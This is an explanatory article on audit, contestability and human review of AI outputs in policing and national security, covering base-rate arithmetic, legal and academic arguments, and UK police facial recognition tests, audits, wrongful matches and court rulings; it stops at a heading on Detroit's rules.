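# Audit, appeal and human review of AI in national security and policing

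## Why check an AI output before the state acts on it

Audit, appeal and human review are safeguards on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by police forces, border agencies, intelligence services and armed forces. These bodies hold far more photographs, travel records, messages and video than their staff can look through, so software goes through them first. Officials then stop, arrest, detain, bar from flights or attack people based partly on the software's results. Supporters argue that somebody independent should examine the software, that the people affected should be able to dispute the result, and that a person with the power to refuse should review it before the state acts. Critics answer that these checks take time and reveal secrets, and some add that they are a formality in practice.

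Four kinds of output matter here: matches, risk scores, flags and proposed targets. A match comes from comparing one record with many others, usually a face with a database of faces. The system reports a possible match when the similarity score passes a set level, called the match threshold. But Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told a US House committee in writing that many police agencies, including the FBI, have their systems return candidates for every search, however poor the resemblance (*Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, 2024). A risk score is a number or grade for how likely someone is to commit a crime or be the victim of one. A flag marks a traveller, message or payment for attention, often because it fits an entry on a watchlist, a list of people an agency wants to identify, stop, search or bar from travelling. A proposed target is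 a person, vehicle or building that software puts forward for attack. The US Department of Defense already uses computer vision to pick out threatening activity, and ultimately potential targets, from thousands of hours of drone footage, according to the law professor Ashley Deeks in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*.

An AI match can lead to an arrest, a score to closer surveillance, a flag to a search or a refused boarding pass, and a proposed target to an air strike. These are all consequential actions, meaning state acts that rest wholly or partly on an AI output and seriously affect a person's liberty, safety, movement or legal status. If nobody acts on a wrong match, the person loses some privacy at most. The serious harm comes with the action, so most of the argument is about what should happen between the output and the action.

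### Three safeguards and the errors they catch

In human review, a person examines an AI output before anyone acts on it and has the authority to reject it. The reviewer looks at one case at a time, and can notice that the man in the photograph is twenty years older than the suspect, or that he was in prison on the night of the crime. If the system is wrong twice as often for one ethnic group as for another, the reviewer will not notice, because that pattern shows up only across hundreds of cases.

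An audit is meant to find such patterns. Someone other than the team that runs a system examines the system and its use against stated standards. Auditors can work before a system goes live and at intervals afterwards. They can measure error rates and find a threshold that is too low or reviewers who approve everything. But an audit doesn't help the traveller at the gate today, and auditors who work from an agency's records carry over any errors in them.

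Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and get it corrected. Challenges usually begin after the state has acted, and they bring in facts that the agency does not hold, such as a shared name, an alibi or a conviction that a court later quashed. They can reveal that officers wrongly stopped someone, but not that the system missed someone, because nobody complains about being overlooked. People also cannot contest a score if they never find out that it lay behind a police visit.

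*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight along similar lines. A real-time layer corrects single outputs before harm occurs, a systemic layer tracks behaviour over many cases so that the system can be retrained or redesigned, and a compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. Contestability has no direct counterpart because it is started by the affected person rather than an overseer. The paper counts oversight as effective only to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, a much stricter test than whether a human took part.

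### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom the agency is looking for. It detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so even with such good accuracy figures, only about 8% of the alerts are right.

Most alerts are wrong because so few of the people screened are actually sought. That share, called the base rate, is 1 in 10,000 here. Reading "0.1% false alarms" as "an alert is 99.9% certain" is an easy mistake, known as the base rate fallacy. Better detection would barely help, because a system that caught all 100 sought people with the same false alarm rate would still be right in only 9% of its alerts.

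If a human reviewer keeps 95% of the true alerts, the benefit of the review depends almost entirely on how many false alerts the reviewer throws out.

| | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are right | Sought people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| Reviewer rejects 20% of false alerts | 85.5 | about 800 | 10% | 14.5 |
| Reviewer rejects 90% of false alerts | 85.5 | about 100 | 46% | 14.5 |

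The general formula, with $p$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the rate at which the system wrongly flags other people, $k$ for the share of true alerts the reviewer keeps and $r$ for the share of false alerts the reviewer rejects, is:

$$\text{share right} = \frac{p\,d\,k}{p\,d\,k + (1-p)\,f\,(1-r)}$$

Without a reviewer, $k=1$ and $r=0$. Written as odds, the same thing comes apart into three pieces:

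$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{d}{f}\times\frac{k}{1-r}$$

The last fraction measures the reviewer's entire contribution to accuracy. It is 9.5 for the careful reviewer (0.95 divided by 0.10) and about 1.2 for the lax one. It is exactly 1 for a reviewer who approves every alert, and also for one who rejects half the alerts at random, so a high rejection rate doesn't by itself show that review improves accuracy. In this example, the careful reviewer rejects about 83% of all alerts and the lax one about 19%. An agency with lax reviewers could truthfully announce that its staff overrule the machine in almost one case in five, even though 90% of the people it goes on to stop are the wrong people.

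These numbers are invented and based on the assumption that every false alert is equally easy to spot. In practice, a blurred photograph that causes a false alert may well mislead the reviewer too.

Real screening can be even more lopsided than this. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, from the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, cites official figures for the first months of airline passenger screening in Austria in 2019. The system processed 7,633,867 records and produced about 490 hits a day, but only 51 matches were confirmed, or about one per 150,000 records. The group says the system wrongly flagged thousands of innocent passengers, who may face police investigation or refusal of entry. However, according to the same figures, airport staff intervened in only 30 cases, which suggests that verification removed nearly all of the false hits before a passenger met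 an officer. If so, the review worked, but it required several hundred checks a day.

### Wasted hours, and harm that nobody can undo

One argument for the safeguards, which does not depend on rights, is that false alerts waste investigators' time. At ten minutes each, the 1,090 alerts in the example take about 180 hours to check, and all but 15 of those hours are spent on people nobody was looking for. Laperruque told the committee that investigators who chase bad leads leave real dangers unattended, and that staff who hear constant false alarms stop reacting when a true one arrives. This argument supports audit more clearly than review, because the hours are spent on review. Laperruque asked for independent testing before an agency buys a system and regularly afterwards, at the settings the agency will actually use.

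A committee of the US National Academies had reached a similar conclusion earlier. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reported little evidence that the programs then searching databases for terrorists had been effectively evaluated. The committee wanted all such programs, including classified ones, to be evaluated before deployment, with independent oversight and meaningful redress for people wrongly harmed. It also thought that identifying terrorists automatically was not feasible. Software has improved enormously since 2008, so that judgment may need revisiting, but terrorists are still rare and the base rate problem remains.

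For harm to individuals, American lawyers usually begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had drawn disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he had recovered, and his payments were due to end before he could have a hearing. To decide whether the Constitution entitled him to one first, the judges weighed three factors:

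1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that he would receive all the withheld benefits if he won a later hearing, so only uninterrupted income was at stake. The decision to stop benefits rested mostly on doctors' reports, which officials can weigh on paper. The procedure already gave him the agency's reasons, access to the evidence through a representative and a chance to reply before payments stopped. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that the loss of benefits had led to foreclosure on the family's home and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

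For most consequential actions, the back-pay reasoning instead favors more checking beforehand. A court can compensate someone for a week in a cell but cannot return the week, and a hearing after an air strike cannot help the person it killed. Ten minutes of questioning at an airport needs less prior checking. The arithmetic above belongs under the second factor, and the case shows how much such figures depend on the denominator. The parties offered reversal rates for the same benefits program that ranged from 58.6%, counting one class of appealed decisions, down to 3.3% overall. An agency reporting the accuracy of a face recognition system can choose its denominator in the same way. On the third factor, the Court accepted that at some point the burden of a further safeguard outweighs its benefit. *Mathews* is American constitutional law and no court applies it to targeting in war, but its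 three factors are useful for laying out the disagreement anywhere.

### Citron on the cost of opening up the software

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that judges who apply this test to software will weigh the costs and benefits incorrectly. To challenge a computer's decision properly, a person may need to have an expert examine the program, and a court that compares the whole expense with one claimant's benefits will refuse. But if the expert finds a faulty rule, programmers can fix it once and improve every later case at almost no further cost. Suppose the examination costs $200,000 and saves each person an average of $5 in expected harm. The expense far exceeds the benefit to one claimant, but the examination pays for itself after 40,000 cases, and government systems often handle more than that. The court should therefore compare the expense with the benefit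 per case multiplied by the number of cases.

Her leading example is Colorado's automated benefits system, whose programmers changed more than 900 rules while coding them. The analogy with current AI is imperfect. An expert can find and correct a wrong rule in a benefits program, but a model that learned from data has no single line to repair, and retraining it may fix one error and introduce another. This makes the saving per case less certain, but it doesn't justify returning to a single-case comparison, because the same model still handles all the cases.

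Citron also doubts that a hearing is impartial when one side is a computer. Even a hearing officer with no prejudice against anyone involved can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Later experiments measure this bias. She proposes an audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each decision, training about the bias, and a written explanation from any officer who relies on the computer. She also proposes that agencies run test scenarios through the software before launch and after every policy change.

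Her remark about one-sided learning is perhaps the most useful for security work. If a terrorist slips past a screening system and boards a plane, officials will study the failure, but they probably will not if the system flags a four-year-old as a possible terrorist. When only the first kind of error is corrected, the system drifts toward flagging more people. Complaints from those people are one of the few sources of information that could counter this drift, so an agency has a practical reason to want them. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) proposes that regulators be able to test scoring systems and that individuals be able to challenge scores that misclassify them. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article that Citron co-wrote, sets a stricter standard, under which agencies should adopt such tools only where they strengthen the agency's legitimacy.

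### Deeks's double black box

Citron writes mostly about welfare offices, where a determined claimant can at least find out that a decision exists. Deeks writes about agencies that work in secret. Her Just Security essay describes two black boxes, one inside the other. The outer one is classification, which hides national security decisions from the public and from most of the people who might check them. The inner one is the AI, because users and even programmers generally cannot see why it produced a given recommendation. As a result, even the officials who make these hidden decisions cannot fully explain them.

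*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her 2025 book, describes the consequences for an agency. Its lawyers may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a system, so they cannot tell whether anyone collected that data unlawfully. Engineers make value judgments when they choose which outcomes the system should favour. She calls the problem that follows a mistake "double unaccountability", because observers may not know which agency acted and nobody has settled who is responsible for an algorithm's error. She cites a precedent from before AI tools were common, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how certain National Security Agency surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises such surveillance.

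Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even in well-meaning people with ordinary human biases, and that outsiders with access correct for this. She looks mainly to Congress, the courts, inspectors general and government lawyers. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, agrees about the problem but is less sure that this oversight would fix it. Rules for reporting covert action to Congress are written for separate, identifiable operations, whereas software that supports a battlefield command may run continuously. It is unclear what the agency should report, or whether legislators' staff could understand it.

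The Double Black Box makes a structural argument, which by its nature comes with few documented failures. To test it, an examiner with security clearance could compare the errors in a classified system with those in a similar system that operates openly. If the classified system did no worse, Deeks's argument about competence would be much weaker, though her point about accountability would stand.

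### What the safeguards cost

The same example also supports an argument against human review. The careful reviewer spares about 900 people a wrongful stop but lets go 4.5 of the people the agency was looking for, or 200 people spared for each one let go. With the lax reviewer, about 44 are spared for each one let go. An official who thinks a single missed attacker could kill hundreds of people might reasonably prefer no reviewer given those ratios, even before counting any delay from review. The same National Research Council committee that asked for redress thought future attacks could be as serious as September 11 or worse.

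The strength of this argument depends on the act. If officers acted on every raw alert, they would act against about 11 wrong people for each right one. Many people would accept that ratio for a second look at a passport, but hardly anyone would accept it for a month's detention or a killing. Officers can often take a mild, reversible step at once and delay the severe one until somebody has checked the alert. In the remaining cases, the severe act is the only one available and time is very short. Agencies could find out how common these cases are by logging how long each review took, how long officials really had, and how often a wanted person got away during the review.

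Disclosure could also help people evade the system. The National Research Council noted that terrorist groups already use encryption, code words and multiple identities to obscure the data. A person who learns why the system flagged him knows what to change, and even learning that he is on a list tells him that he is being watched. Citron concedes much of this, accepting that national security may outweigh the case for giving advance notice to people on the No Fly List, the US list of people barred from flying, and for publishing the program's code.

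The objection is strongest against contestability, which requires telling the affected person something, and much weaker against an audit by people with security clearance. Patel adds that agencies tend to overstate what they must hide, noting that Congress made the government review major opinions of the surveillance court for declassification and that the public now understands programs that were secret for years. This shows that more disclosure is possible, but to establish that it was harmless, one would need to know whether targets changed their behaviour after a release and whether detection fell. The agencies hold that evidence and have an interest in the answer, so an outsider with security clearance would have to examine it.

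Military planners also object that rivals will not wait. If two forces find targets from similar sensor data and one stops to review, the other may fire first. US policy on military AI now leans toward faster adoption. Laperruque told Congress that winning an AI arms race means deploying systems that work and that respect constitutional values. That is a fair point about national purpose, but it is not much help to a commander with ninety seconds to decide. I think Deeks has a better answer, which is that speed is itself a danger when autonomous cyber tools on both sides could clash and escalate to armed conflict without any human decision to fight. Exercises could test the planners' objection by giving two teams the same scenario, having one of them review each target, and counting the correct attacks, wrong attacks and losses on each side. The objection does not apply to police forces,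 which have no such rival.

AI outputs should also be compared with the human judgment they replace. Officials working alone misidentify faces and act on prejudice, so a safeguard that drives an agency back to unaided judgment could leave people worse off. Citron grants that a prejudiced official consistently harms one group, while errors in code are more likely to affect a mix of people. Face recognition has been a counterexample. Laperruque cites a US government study in which some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. A fair comparison would test officials alone, software alone and the two together on the same past cases, and check the results against the truth. But agencies learn the truth mostly about people they acted against.

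### When the reviewer is there in name only

The remaining objection comes from people who want more control over AI. They argue that a reviewer who rubber-stamps outputs is worse than none, because everyone else becomes less careful. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes developers who offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance when hardly anyone has examined what the human does. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* says the reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time, or institutional backing to challenge the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can add their own errors and biases, and that bad design can make a person responsible for preventing harm they have no means to prevent.

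*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, finds human review workable for narrow tools that return a score or a match. The officer does not need to check how the software works, only whether the result makes sense given everything else the officer knows. Review is harder for general-purpose AI that reads the files and writes the analysis. Checking that analysis properly takes the time and expertise that the tool was supposed to save, so a force cannot have both real review and the full saving.

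This objection is also the easiest to settle with evidence. A signature on a form shows very little, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's, and that auditors sample cases where reviewer and machine agreed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software testing, has measures that transfer well: the typical review time against the time available, the rate of overrides against the machine's known error rate, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the queue from the example contains 100 planted false alerts, the careful reviewer will reject about 90 and the lax one about 20. The test also needs some known true alerts, because otherwise a reviewer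 who rejects everything would score best.

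## Police facial recognition in Britain and Detroit

By late 2026, a national laboratory, a data regulator, a policing inspectorate and two courts had each examined some part of how British police use facial recognition. Few other security uses of AI have had so much outside scrutiny, so Britain is a good place to see which errors each safeguard catches. Detroit is a useful comparison because its police settled a lawsuit by accepting binding rules on what officers may do with a match.

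### From a picture to an arrest

A retrospective search starts after a crime, when an investigator has a picture of an unknown person from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The investigator sends this picture, called the probe, to a trained operator, who runs it against the Police National Database (PND). The PND holds about 19 million photographs of people taken into police custody. The software scores how closely the probe resembles each stored face and lists the best candidates above the match threshold. The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any likely match to the investigator, who looks again and should then seek other evidence. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its testing, police run about 25,000 such searches a month and treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

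In live facial recognition, officers draw up a watchlist of people they want to find and point cameras at a street. The system compares every passing face with the list. If a similarity score passes the threshold, officers nearby get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. They can then ask questions, check documents or take fingerprints, and arrest the person if there are grounds. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone else.

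The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, began piloting a third kind of facial recognition on 17 November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices*, 100 officers can photograph someone in front of them and search custody pictures for a match on the spot. The algorithm comes from the Japanese company NEC, which also supplies the algorithm in Mobile Fortify, the app US immigration agents use.

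A live search compares everyone who walks past the camera with a short list, while a retrospective search compares a picture with everyone in a database. The people in the database won't know it happened unless an officer turns up. In a retrospective search for a burglary case, an operator may have hours to compare the pictures, but an officer beside a camera van has to decide before the person is out of sight.

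### What the laboratory measured

In late 2023 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the Cognitec software used to search for faces in the Police National Database (PND). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. Researchers recruited 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and collected custody-style portraits, phone pictures, ordinary camera shots and selfies of them. They mixed reference pictures of the volunteers with about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between white, Asian and Black people.

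The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The detection rate is the share of searches in the first group that found the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share in the second group that still returned somebody. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates for people who aren't in the database, and all of those are wrong.

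| Match threshold | Detection rate | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a setting of 0.80, the lower of the two on which the laboratory based its significance tests, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact ratio is uncertain because the white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself and so probably rests on very few false matches. Race alone also describes the pattern poorly, since the rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9%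 for Black women, and people over 41 had hardly any false positives.

Suppose half the people whose pictures police submit are in the database. At the 0.80 rates, about 5% of searches for Black subjects that return a match would be false positives, compared with about 0.04% for white subjects. An officer who sees the same score in both cases cannot tell that the match for the Black subject is more likely to be false.

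A false match harms somebody in the database, who becomes a possible suspect, rather than the person in the probe picture. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group. The laboratory also calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if police submitted pictures of each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men were 29% of those candidates, although they make up about 69% of arrests. Black women were 9% of the candidates and 1% of arrests. The real database doesn't hold equal numbers of each group, so the real shares will differ.

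The true rates on the PND could be well above or below those in the table, because the test differed from police work in two ways. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike a lot of CCTV, and the PND is over a hundred times larger than the test database. More stored faces mean more chances of a lookalike. When the same laboratory tested the live recognition software that Essex Police uses, a watchlist ten times longer produced roughly ten times as many false positives. Poor pictures may reduce false positives, since they tend to score lower against everybody.

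### Who knew about the bias

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, as early as 2022, the Home Office's own tests showed more false positives for women than for men, and varying performance across racial groups. The policing minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), that the laboratory's draft findings reached the Home Office in March 2024 and ministers in October 2024, that the final report followed in April 2025, and that the government published an updated version that December.

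Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but restored the old setting within weeks after forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the share of searches producing a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. At the 2024 volume of searches, that is nearly 9,000 fewer searches a month producing a potential match. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the PND for the council, said it reversed the change to protect the public from people who could cause harm, DESIblitz reported.

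The forces had a real concern, because a lost lead in a rape case could leave a rapist free. But 56% and 14% are the shares of searches that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced detection by only 7 percentage points. The much bigger fall in practice could mean that blurred CCTV images of the right people no longer passed the threshold, or that most of the lost candidates had been wrong. The council could have found out by rerunning a few hundred solved cases at both settings. If most of the culprits had disappeared from the results at the higher setting, the forces would have had a strong case. A setting of 0.85 might be a compromise, since in the laboratory it kept detection at 97.4% with a false positive rate of 0.2%.

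The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office's summary gives a detection rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If the threshold is that low, the police are using the software in the range where the bias is measurable.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, some 20 months after the Home Office did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Neither the ICO's nor the Home Office's public account of the test explains the delay. The people who had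 commissioned the audit decided who saw it. While only they knew the result, they returned to the setting with the larger bias, under pressure from users. An outside regulator might have accepted that choice, but it would at least have asked for the evidence on lost leads.

### What the regulator and the inspectors found

The ICO was already auditing police use of the technology, and by August 2026 it had audited five forces with their consent. Its *Facial recognition in policing* reports 107 recommendations. The forces fully accepted 93 and partly accepted the other 14, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Compliance was generally better for live than for retrospective searches, although live cameras attract most of the public debate. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating on retrospective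 searches because it had no policy for using the PND and had not defined who was responsible for what.

A sixth audit, of the Metropolitan Police, followed the same pattern in November 2026. It produced 29 recommendations, and the three urgent ones all concerned retrospective searches, as Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports. The force's data protection officer seemed detached from oversight of these searches, and the ICO could not confirm that investigators deleted probe pictures on time.

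These audits cover policies, records, training and responsibilities. They can show that a force never checked its software for bias, but they don't measure the bias. Measuring it requires running thousands of searches with known answers, as the laboratory did.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) called retrospective facial recognition search a valuable tool in its November 2026 findings, summarised in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. But it warned that less experienced investigators didn't always understand the need to corroborate a match. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds figures from an accompanying Home Office survey of 779 Police National Database (PND) users. About a third of officers either thought a match counts as legal evidence of identification,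 which it doesn't, or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition search in the past year.

The police's internal checks were weaker still. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its retrospective search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more, but seven had no auditor and two had auditors who could not access the Police National Database. Another 22 sent in incomplete returns or none. So 31 of the 43 forces, about 72%, could not show that they had met the 1% requirement.

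By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches, but their records are so poor that this is weak evidence that there were none. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the software's bias had contributed to any. They also found photographs in the searchable database that police should have deleted, so some people were at risk of a false match only because a force had ignored the retention rules.

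### Essex and Croydon

In a published assessment, Essex Police claimed one false match in more than 383,000 live scans. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, noticed that the force had justified its threshold of "0.6 or above" with a laboratory test of NEC's software, although it used Corsight's. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, so a threshold that is safe for one may not be safe for another.

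The force then stopped using its cameras because of possible accuracy and bias problems. The public learned of the pause from the ICO's audit in March 2026, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* notes that the force's own list of deployments ends on 26 August, before the ICO's visit in November 2025. The ICO still rated the force's data protection for live recognition "reasonable", which is consistent with the pause because staff had noticed a risk, reported it upwards and stopped, as a well-run force should.

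Two tests of the Corsight software, published at about the same time, gave different detection rates for people on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory found that the software detected 89% of them. It wrongly flagged about 1 in 5,700 other people with a watchlist of 18,000, and about 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. Cambridge University researchers tested it with paid actors at the force's operational threshold of 55 and found a detection rate of only 50.7%, with very few false matches. Street conditions such as lighting and camera angle may explain much of the gap, but confirming this would require a test with the same people and cameras at both sites.

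Both tests found that false alerts were rare, so it matters little to innocent passers-by which figure is right. It matters a lot for the case for scanning crowds, because the lower figure means that the system misses nearly half the wanted people who walk past. The tests agree more on race than they seem to. Cambridge found that the system was more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist, and the laboratory measured recognition rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the official summary from Science & Technology in Policing, describes the laboratory's differences at thresholds 55 and 63 as not statistically significant, but a second test pointing in the same direction makes chance a less likely explanation. Essex has since revised its procedures and said it is confident about restarting.

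The strongest evidence for live facial recognition comes from Croydon in south London, where police ran 15 fixed cameras in a shopping district from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the system produced one false alert. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people who walked past. Those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnap.

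London's wider figures are similar. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true. That is 99.5%, compared with only 8% in the invented example with 1,000,000 people. The base rate is still low, but at this threshold the software wrongly flags about 3 people in a million instead of 1,000, so false alerts no longer outnumber true ones in this use.

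Arrest figures need more careful reading. Police in Suffolk recorded four arrests over three deployments, but two came on a day when the system raised no alerts. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces and made 26 arrests, about one for every 15,600 faces. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven, so a correct match often gave no reason for an arrest. The Home Office reports that overall crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. Without a similar area that had no cameras to compare it with, nobody can say how much of that drop the cameras caused.

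### Two wrong matches

In January 2026 Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, had run a retrospective facial recognition search that wrongly linked him to the suspect. Officers handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Thames Valley said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. The force told Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. He is claiming damages from both forces.

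The human review took place but failed, which is less surprising given how the software selects candidates. It searches millions of faces for the one most like the suspect's, and then an officer checks whether the two look alike. If the suspect isn't in the database, the officer sees the closest lookalike on file. Most people also find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, according to laboratory studies.

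Officers who approve most of these lookalikes improve the odds that a match is correct by a factor of only about 1.2, like the lax reviewer in the earlier example. A second officer making the same comparison would add even less, because a resemblance that fooled one is likely to fool the other. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face would help much more. Suppose phone or bank records put 90% of real culprits near the scene but only 2% of innocent lookalikes from another city. Records that placed a suspect there would then improve the odds 45-fold (90 divided by 2). These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the inspectors' finding on corroboration matters more than whether an officer looked at the pictures.

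On 23 February 2024, a live facial recognition system near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked for proof of identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He says the stop lasted 30 minutes. The law blog Inforrm reports that his brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson.

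Brothers may look so similar that neither software nor an officer on the street can tell them apart. In practice, officers checked the match by stopping Thompson, and he had to prove it was wrong. Police statistics would accurately record this as one false alert among thousands of true ones, but officers can't learn from a low error rate how to treat someone who says the machine is wrong. They could keep such stops short by accepting ordinary documents and not treating a refusal to give fingerprints as a sign of guilt.

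### What the courts decided

Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the first major British challenge to live facial recognition. South Wales Police had probably scanned his face while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the technology was unlawful. The rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up cameras, and the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had also breached its equality duty, because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not ban the technology, and they rejected the argument that its use had been disproportionate.

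Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second case against the Metropolitan Police, arguing that the force's policy still gave officers too much discretion. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), decided on 21 April, the High Court rejected this argument because the policy allows live recognition only in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for each deployment. Hotspots come from a map of small hexagons, each of which must be in the top quarter of its police area for crime over three years. Officers can add "operational experience", which the court took to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's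 hunch.

The court considered only the policy of September 2024, which the force adopted seven months after stopping Thompson, so it didn't decide whether the stop itself was lawful. The claimants didn't ask the court whether the policy was proportionate, or bring a claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges win. On Inforrm's reading, the court never examined whether it was necessary to search for people suspected of each listed offence. The judges declined to consider permanent camera networks like the one in Croydon, calling the matter speculation.

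The ruling therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that London's police have written down who may go on a watchlist and where the cameras may go. A force could pass that test even if its software performed badly or its officers ignored what people told them. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

### The planned law

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a dedicated law on police facial recognition. Police would have to show that each live deployment is proportionate and based on intelligence, and that independent testers have checked their technology for bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) also promises a single oversight body to take over and expand the work of existing ones, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

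The government says that in extreme cases this body could take enforcement action that might lead a court to grant an injunction against a force. That is a more limited power than the ability to pause deployments described in press reports. An injunction would be binding, but seeking one takes time. If the body had existed in 2024, it would have needed to know about the PND results before it could act, so a duty to send it every test result promptly may matter more than the injunction.

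The announcement does not include independent approval of each live deployment, which 12 civil liberties groups had asked for in June. It also does not mention any duty to tell people that a search has made them suspects. People whom officers arrest will probably find out, but those whom officers only visit and question may not.

The legislation is due to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not introduced in Parliament by mid-November 2026. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, wants to know before the bill is introduced which safeguards will be in the act itself and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee has opened its own inquiry.

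The police are also still waiting for replacement software. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought an algorithm that forces could use at settings with no significant differences between groups, and that it expected operational tests early in 2026. It now expects forces to start using the algorithm in 2027. Until then, PND searches use the old algorithm and rely on retrained staff to catch its errors.

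### Detroit's rules on arrests and line-ups

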